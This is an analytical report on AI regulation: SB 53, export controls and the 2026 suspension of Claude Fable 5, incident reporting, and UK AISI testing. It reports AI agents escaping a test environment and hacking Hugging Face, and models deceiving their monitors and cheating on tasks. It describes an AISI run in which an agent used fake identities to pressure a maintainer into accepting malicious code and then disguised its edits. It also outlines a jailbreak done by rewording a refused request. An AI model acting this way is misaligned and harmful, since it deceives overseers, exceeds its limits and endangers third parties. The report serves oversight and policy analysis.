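California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer than any federal law to making a company keep its own safety promises. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the developer fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. The developer can change the framework without anyone's consent, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic could therefore drop its pledge to pause, but it could not lawfully leave such a pledge in its framework and ignore it.

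Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developer to escape its controls. A new jailbreak isn't an incident in itself. The law also sets a high threshold for catastrophe, which CalMatters summarises as an event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage.

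California has acknowledged some of these gaps. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which asked officials for advice on adding more loss-of-control incidents to the reporting duty and on requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. In November his expert panel recommended shortening the reporting period to 48 hours and letting officials order an emergency shutdown. Neither recommendation is law yet, and SB 53 gives no official the power to suspend a model.

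New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law provides a power to shut down a system. Illinois's SB 315 will add annual audits from 2028. An auditor might find a weakness that the company had missed or not disclosed, but the weakness could be almost a year old by then.

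### Whether California's suit would change the product

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The case concerns a July attack in which agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair or fraudulent practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta can bring these old legal claims without showing that the attack met the definitions in SB 53.

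In part of the case, Bonta argues that OpenAI's assurances about safety and security were deceptive because the company was developing models that ignored instructions, cheated on tasks and deceived the systems monitoring them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that every major laboratory has found the same problem and that the suit appears to single it out. It also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

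California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its business practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The changes would mean better monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). They would apply to how OpenAI develops and tests its models. None of the news accounts mentions a request to withdraw ChatGPT or alter a model that customers already use. A successful suit might still indirectly make later products safer, since agents that escape during testing may also behave badly after release.

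The penalties are small by comparison. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. If the court counted each time as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000. They could be far higher if it counted each misled customer separately, and the claim for profits might matter more than either.

The case also gives an idea of how much information an outside authority can get with a subpoena. Bonta opened his investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (The Vanguard, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026, citing CyberScoop). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's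 office. Whoever is right, the state sued four months after the attack without the answers it wanted, and it would have to go back to a judge to get them.

Other state suits target the product more directly. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June over the safety of ChatGPT. According to PPC Land (2026), it is seeking an injunction, damages and up to $10,000 per violation under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Eight states filed another consumer-protection suit in October. According to the Associated Press, the states' complaints include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of paranoia and chatbots that only pretend to be agreeable and compassionate. If the states win, a court could order OpenAI to change how ChatGPT talks to people. American consumer law may be a better tool than the EU's AI Act for dealing with a model that flatters vulnerable users.

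### Britain's testers and China's regulator

Britain has a better-funded testing body than the United States, but one with no stronger legal powers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of a government department, tests frontier models with the companies' consent, in some cases before release. No statute allows it to demand access, publish a binding finding or restrict a model. The government said in 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but no frontier AI bill is before Parliament. If AISI found that an update had weakened a safeguard, it could tell the company and ministers. Ministers would then have to persuade the company to act or find another regulator whose powers covered the problem.

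In China, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies enforce rules for generative AI services that took effect in August 2023. Providers must give inspectors technical help and, on request, explain their training data and algorithms. A provider that finds illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model, for example by further training, and report the matter. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. When a provider breaks the rules, the authorities can order it to correct the fault by a deadline and can suspend the service if it refuses or if the case is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked.

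These powers would allow the Chinese government to act quickly against a weakened safeguard, without proof of a systemic risk, and to order a repair instead of a shutdown. But "illegal content" in China includes political speech that the government dislikes, so officials can use the same order against a model that helps with explosives and a model that criticises the Communist Party. The Cyberspace Administration is also a party body, and a company is unlikely to beat it in court on a matter the leadership cares about.

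### The orders against ChatGPT and Grok

Regulators had restricted deployed chatbots well before the Fable 5 case. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy and gave the company 20 days to explain how it would comply. It acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which predates ChatGPT. The authority objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on personal data, gave people too little information and didn't check users' ages. It also cited a data leak ten days earlier.

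OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing Italians' data, so it blocked access there. In April the authority set out what the company had to change. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data for training and an age check. The case shows that a national regulator can take a chatbot offline within days and use the ban to obtain changes. But apart from the age check, the changes had little to do with what ChatGPT would say. A jailbreak for writing malicious code would not normally have given the authority grounds to act, because such a jailbreak need not involve personal data.

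The actions over Grok responded to something closer to a failed safeguard. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexual images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia blocked it the next day. The company then restricted the editing of images of real people, and both countries restored access after receiving assurances. Neither government needed to establish whether a safeguard had weakened or had never worked, because users were already publishing the images.

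Britain acted more slowly. On 12 January Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act. The Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and in the most serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a service. Ofcom could act because Grok's images were appearing on a social network. When the case began, the Act covered a chatbot only if it let users share content with one another, searched the web or published pornography. A chatbot that privately gave one user instructions for a weapon could fall outside the Act.

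Blocking a service in one country also leaves the same model running everywhere else. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within their borders, but users abroad could still alter pictures of people living there. xAI's own restriction was more useful to the two countries, which is a reason to treat a national block mainly as a way to put pressure on the provider.

### A loosened classifier under these laws

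Suppose the provider that loosened its biological-weapons classifier in the European example had done so for American customers. CAISI might notice if it had an agreement with the provider and happened to test the new setting, but it could not order the provider to restore the old one. The FTC would have a case if the provider had kept advertising the stricter protection. California could seek a penalty if the provider's published framework had promised that protection, and its attorney general could ask a judge for an injunction under the state's unfair competition law. If the provider had described its safeguards only in general terms, the FTC and California would both have much weaker cases.

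In Britain, AISI could run the test, but Ofcom would probably have no jurisdiction over a private conversation about a pathogen. A data-protection authority would have even less basis to act, because the answers contain no personal data. The Chinese authorities could order the provider to restore the classifier if they treated the answers as illegal content.

American law also gives companies a reason to be vague about their safeguards. A deception case needs a claim that turned out to be false, so a company that publishes exact figures for its safeguards takes a greater legal risk than one that says only that it takes safety seriously. SB 53 limits this incentive by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But each company writes its own framework, and the easiest way to comply when it expects trouble keeping a specific commitment is to replace that commitment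 with a vague one.

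## The American suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad, to make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 within a day. Neither CAISI, the FTC nor a state attorney general can force a shutdown that quickly. The model had been on sale for three days when the order arrived, and customers waited nineteen days to get it back. The case shows that a government can stop a deployed model quickly. It is harder to judge whether the government had good reason to, because most of what the public knows about the danger comes from the government and Anthropic.

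### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic said that before the launch, the American government, UK AISI and several private organisations had helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had a financial interest in keeping Fable 5 on sale. This makes its warning more credible than a rival's would have been. A source told Politico that the administration had asked for feedback, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, but Fortune (2026) could not establish why Amazon was testing the model or when it first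 told Anthropic.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who suggested that he call Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos, largely because attackers could use such a model against the financial system. Jassy told him about the bypass but also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models, as Fortune (2026) reported.

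The two sides disagree about what happened next. Administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. They also told Politico that when they first tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, they heard he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false", according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. A person close to the company said that officials first contacted Amodei around noon on Friday, that he joined the discussions about 75 minutes later, and that Anthropic offered them other executives in the meantime. He then took part in three calls with officials including Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

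If the second account is right, Amodei had about four hours to discuss the problem before the order arrived. A source on Anthropic's side told Fortune that the company suddenly had 90 minutes to remove the model. According to the Atlantic Council, a White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort" after officials had spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate.

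Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Export law doesn't count American citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, so they could still lawfully use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

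The order closed the bypass only because Anthropic did not already know its users' nationalities. If it had, it could have complied and kept selling the unrepaired model to Americans, even though a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one.

### How dangerous the bypass was

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's AI "czar", gave the fullest public statement of the government's case. The day after the order, he wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it had issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. He said the government would lift the restriction once Anthropic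 repaired the flaw. Sacks also described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", as quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

Semafor also reported a concern that a group linked to China might already have used the same method, but it could not find out what evidence officials had. Anthropic replied that nobody in the government had raised Chinese access during the calls, and that the company blocks its products inside China. This block is not very reassuring, because Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract capabilities from its models by questioning them systematically.

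Anthropic maintained that Amodei had been asked to withdraw a product over a minor finding. The company said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed a few simple, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it acknowledged that the model had also written code to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's strongest evidence in that second account was its report that three less capable models (its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, taking Fable 5 offline did not stop attackers from using other models to get what Amazon's researchers had obtained from it.

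However, these tests covered what the technique had produced, while the government was also worried about what it could produce. Amazon's researchers used code with known flaws, so it is unsurprising that weaker models could find them too. The results don't show how Fable 5 would have performed if a skilled attacker had used the technique on unfamiliar software. The most important question is whether the technique exposed any capability unique to Mythos, and the public has to rely largely on Anthropic's word that it did not.

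Some outsiders have supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security expert known for her work on programmes that reward people for reporting software flaws, read Amazon's report and called the bypass simple. By her account, the model refused an open request for a security review but produced repairs when the researchers reworded the task, and the researchers then turned its output into scripts by a manual process. This is a weaker result than getting the model to write a working attack unaided. The blogger thezvi goes further in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, arguing that the safeguards worked as intended and that there was therefore no jailbreak.

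More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous. Their number is less informative than it seems, because most of them were probably relying on other people's descriptions of the report. Moussouris appears to have been the only outside expert to have read it, according to a remark of hers that thezvi quotes.

The most useful independent test came from CAISI. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested the original and repaired safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order. But only Anthropic has made the finding public, and the administration had told CAISI that month to stop publishing its assessments. The available evidence favours Anthropic's description of what Amazon found, though officials may have known something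 more.

### A law written for exports

The Commerce letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, so the first commentators had to guess which power the government had used. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* pointed to a power over exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Rozenshtein thought Commerce might be treating the models' dangerous answers as controlled technical information. The letter showed that Commerce had instead imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves, under two other provisions.

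The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS, the department's export-control agency, uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

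Commerce cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

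Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind. The rule Commerce used is about Russian and Chinese spies, so it is a weak basis for cutting off users such as a hospital in Canada.

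### Whether using a model is an export

The government's more basic difficulty was that export controls apply when someone receives a controlled item, but Fable 5's weights stayed on the provider's servers.

For foreigners inside the United States, the government relied on the idea of a "deemed export". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an Indian engineer in California reads a controlled chip design, the law treats the employer as having exported the design to India.

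Giving a foreign employee of Anthropic access to the weights is probably a release of this kind. The case is much weaker for an ordinary customer, who never sees the weights, the source code or the model's architecture. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also took the approach that a customer's remote use of software is not an export unless the provider also transfers technology or source code. Cloud companies had relied on these opinions for years, and all three were still on the BIS website when Commerce wrote to Anthropic.

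Commerce's best reply would probably be that a foreign laboratory could acquire some of Fable 5's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to an enormous number of questions. The laboratory could do this without obtaining Fable 5's weights. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, but computers run object code, which people mostly can't. An expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a conversation with Fable 5 a release.

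Commerce could instead have argued that particular answers were controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required for developing, producing or using an item, so a detailed answer about building a controlled cyber tool might qualify. But the letter did not identify any such item, and this argument would not be a reason to require a licence for a customer who wanted help with a spreadsheet.

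Congress was already considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would settle the question by letting BIS control remote access to items covered by export law. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this authority. The bill is not conclusive evidence of that, because legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has, but together with BIS's own opinions it makes the critics' argument the stronger one.

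Other laws would not obviously have served the government better. A rule issued under President Biden had put model weights on the export-control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was scrapping the rule. The president can also restrict foreign transactions under emergency economic powers, and the Treasury has used its sanctions on Russia to limit some cloud services. But those powers exclude "informational materials", to protect the free exchange of information, and a model's answers may well qualify.

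A court nearly had the chance to rule on some of these issues. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. It asked a judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. Legion also raised the exception for informational materials.

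Legion dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No judge ruled on whether access to a model is an export. Commerce can therefore use the theory that it is again, and the next company to receive such an order will have to obey it at once without knowing whether it is lawful.

### The return, the repair and its price

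The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. These partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to the organisations on a list attached to the letter, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

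The model with fewer safeguards thus came back first. This makes sense if the government mainly cared about who was using the models, since it had approved Mythos 5's users, while almost anyone could buy Fable 5. The letter also removed a practical problem with the ban on foreign employees, which had been in force for two weeks. Rozenshtein had warned that the ban could keep out some of the researchers needed for the repair.

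Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to customers worldwide the next day. By then the company had added the new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would block new techniques.

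When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. A user who tried Amazon's technique after the repair might get much the same help from Opus 4.8. The repair is still worthwhile if the technique could have given users access to Fable 5's greater abilities, but Anthropic says it never did.

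The new classifier blocks more of programmers' harmless requests, although Anthropic did not say how many more in its announcement. The safety margin already blocked many uses that Anthropic says it would prefer to allow. Some of the people affected are defenders trying to fix their own software. If the original bypass was as minor as Anthropic claims, the suspension made Fable 5 less useful for little gain in safety.

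In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. These terms go well beyond the flaw that Amazon found, but they are too vague for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic is keeping them.

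In its own, more specific list, the company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and a share of its computing power for government research. It also set up a team to watch around the clock for reports of jailbreaks, and began drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

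Mythos 5 remained under a kind of informal control after Lutnick's letter ended the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic said the same day that it was still coordinating with the government on which further partners could have Mythos 5. Under EU law, the Commission can make a provider's commitments binding in a formal decision, whereas the US government kept its influence mainly because Anthropic knew the government could send another letter.

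### Who decided, and on what evidence

In July, members of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about the order. He would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department handled assessments and named CAISI.

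Kessler's answer makes CAISI's opinion of the original safeguards important. If its researchers had already judged them extraordinarily strong by 12 June, the order must have rested on something else, such as the suspected Chinese use or Mythos's underlying capabilities. If they reached that opinion only afterwards, the government shut down the model before its own testers had finished. That may be reasonable in an emergency, but then the government should have said so and reviewed the order as soon as the results arrived. Neither CAISI nor BIS has said publicly whether CAISI reached its opinion before or after the order.

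The order was quick partly because few people had to approve it. Kessler told the committee that an "is informed" letter doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications. Anthropic had no hearing and no written account of the evidence. The government issued the binding order about a day after Jassy's warning, then took eighteen days to withdraw it, and customers spent most of that time waiting on a private negotiation.

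If a real universal jailbreak had been spreading, responding within a day would have been impressive, and the EU's ordinary procedure would have been far too slow. But an authority that skips checks before issuing an order needs quicker ones afterwards. Legion's lawsuit was the only outside check on this order's legality, and the government withdrew the order before a judge could rule. Anthropic itself said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

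### The earlier fight with the Pentagon

The order also came from an administration already in court against Anthropic. They had disagreed over how the military could use the company's models, and Anthropic had raised concerns about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. They ordered federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

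Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation on 27 August. She found that it violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and rejected what she called the "empty invocation of national security", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She described the government's record of its reasons as "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported that she thought the Pentagon had punished the company for its criticism, and that the government was likely to fight the ruling.

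The ruling concerned a different order, issued by a different department under a different law, so it doesn't prove that the Fable 5 suspension was retaliation. There is also evidence against retaliation. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, Sacks said from the start that the government wanted to lift the restriction, and Commerce lifted it in under three weeks. A government trying to destroy the company would probably have kept the restriction in place longer.

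Still, the administration gave people reasons to be suspicious. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about every frontier model, but Commerce restricted only Anthropic's, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Officials also made remarks that had nothing to do with the quality of a classifier. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company, and another official told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that some colleagues had wanted to give Anthropic a chance and now felt betrayed.

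Officials also complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. That order set up a voluntary scheme and did not require companies to withdraw a model on request. But Kessler warned in July that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that ignored the order's pathway. Under that threat, a company's choice to take part is not entirely free. Altman, whose company had restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request, did not object to extensive safety testing, according to The Straits Times, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

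## Finding out that a safeguard has weakened

An authority can't judge a weakened safeguard or order a repair until it learns that something has changed, and the company usually knows first. The American government heard about the Fable 5 bypass because Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to White House officials, but an authority can't count on being told this way. Incident reports, whistleblowers, outside researchers, government tests and evaluators inside the company all help it find out, but a provider that quietly loosened a classifier could still escape notice for months.

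### Why outsiders seldom notice

Most safeguards run on the provider's servers, where staff can change them without renaming the model or telling customers. Users can notice and discuss a new version of a model, as they did with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, but a change to a classifier is harder to see. A classifier typically scores each request for how harmful it looks and blocks those above a set limit. If the provider raises that limit a little, the only outward sign is that the model answers some questions it used to refuse.

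The best evidence is in the provider's logs, which can record what people asked, what the classifier blocked and which settings were in use. A company that builds a product on the model sees only its own customers' requests. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents widen the information gaps between model developers and companies further down the supply chain.

Anyone with an account can test the model, but only the version the provider is serving that day. Even if an older model is still on sale, the provider may be running it with today's classifiers. Since Fable 5 returned, requests that its new classifier blocks have gone to Opus 4.8, so a careless tester could mistake Opus 4.8's responses for Fable 5's.

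Small tests can also mislead, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a classifier used to let through 1% of dangerous requests and now lets through 3%. A researcher who tries 100 requests should expect about one to get through before the change and three after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 requests, the expected numbers are 10 and 30, and chance is an unlikely explanation. But misuse monitoring is designed to catch accounts that send 1,000 requests about pathogens, so the provider might well close the researcher's account before the test is finished.

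### Company reports and their deadlines

Through incident reports, an authority can learn about problems it didn't know to ask about. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to disclose their evidence and lets the government check it. They add that the state still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

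California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) may currently receive very little information about a "critical safety incident". According to the text of the law on the legal website CounselStack, a report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to hand over logs or say which safeguards were running. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose not to review those from the public, which can be filed through a portal linked from its California Cybersecurity Integration Center.

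The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the office's annual summaries, due from January 2027, will leave out names. Another authority would therefore learn the details only if California decided to pass them on.

The table compares the existing deadlines with the main proposals.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
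| California, expert panel's proposal | Developer | 48 hours; 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk | Not yet law |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | Provider that has signed | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary |
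| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider of the system | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; 15 for most other serious incidents | Depends on the postponed high-risk rules |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Registered outside evaluator | 72 hours for certain imminent risks | Private draft |

For general-purpose models, the AI Act requires only that reports be made "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice specifies how many days that allows.

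The panel that proposed California's 48-hour deadline also proposed a 24-hour limit for imminent catastrophic risks, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Because the law already has a 24-hour limit for imminent danger to life, the proposal would matter most for incidents that are serious but not immediately deadly. In late November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and asked legislators to pass it within 30 days, as Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

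Anthropic's bill would require outside evaluators to report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. This is useful because the warning wouldn't depend on the company. But the bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), so it could remove California's deadlines.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, although the California Assembly's analysis of the bill gives the deadline as 15 days "of the incident". Because the law counts from discovery, a company that monitors its models badly and finds an incident late can also report it late.

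OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. A 48-hour reporting deadline starting from OpenAI's discovery would have expired on 22 July, and a 15-day deadline on 4 August. By 22 July the attack had been over for nine days, and the public had known about it for six. The authority would mainly have learned from a faster report that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

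Another incident took far longer to come out. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this 84 days later, on 10 September. If OpenAI had noticed at once, a 15-day deadline would have required a report by 3 July, and a 48-hour deadline by 20 June. If it noticed only in September, neither deadline would have helped. Shorter deadlines are worth having, but they can only reduce the delay between a company noticing an incident and reporting it.

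The rules in the table also wouldn't cover most weakened safeguards, because they apply to serious incidents or imminent dangers, and a loosened classifier is neither until someone uses it to do harm. Campaigners want California to lower its threshold to cover incidents like the recent hackings, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Code of Practice comes closer because it separately requires providers to update a risk report after a change, but the provider decides whether the change is serious enough to require an update.

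### Whistleblowers, researchers and victims

Employees can report a bad decision before it causes an incident. They may know that a manager loosened a classifier to stop customers complaining, or that nobody ran the usual tests. Some expert testers vaguely sensed a problem with the GPT-4o update that flattered users before OpenAI released it, and such doubts seldom appear in a formal report.

SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The law now covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains a classifier might well qualify, but a support worker who notices a series of strange complaints probably would not. Newsom's panel wants to extend coverage to contractors and former employees, according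 to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Even with better protection, whistleblowers can't report what nobody in the company has noticed, and an authority can't rely on one coming forward whenever it needs information.

Outside researchers are better at finding ways around a safeguard, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, than at telling whether it has weakened. A new jailbreak doesn't show that a safeguard has changed, because the jailbreak may have worked since launch. To know that the safeguard has weakened, a researcher needs to have tried the same technique earlier and failed, and researchers have little reason to keep repeating attacks that don't work.

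Victims may notice an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. They can see the damage but often can't tell which model caused it or whether its safeguards were on. An authority could help by comparing the victim's account with the provider's logs, which is one reason California should probably be required to review reports from the public.

### What UK AISI found in 122 runs

A government body that tests models itself can discover a problem without waiting for an incident report. In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and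 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

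The test conditions differed from ordinary service because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure everything the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat exceeding its limits as the only way to solve the task. The mistake doesn't fully explain the results, since some agents exceeded their limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

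Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five, included an unsanctioned action. That rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would take such an action in a run unaffected by earlier ones, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

AISI's tests are good evidence that a capable model may deceive people in pursuit of a task when some of its protections are off, but much weaker evidence about the service customers use. To find out whether a safeguard had weakened, AISI would have to give the same task to successive versions of the service, with the classifiers both on and off. California may eventually require something similar. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes independent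 testing through all stages of training, development and deployment.

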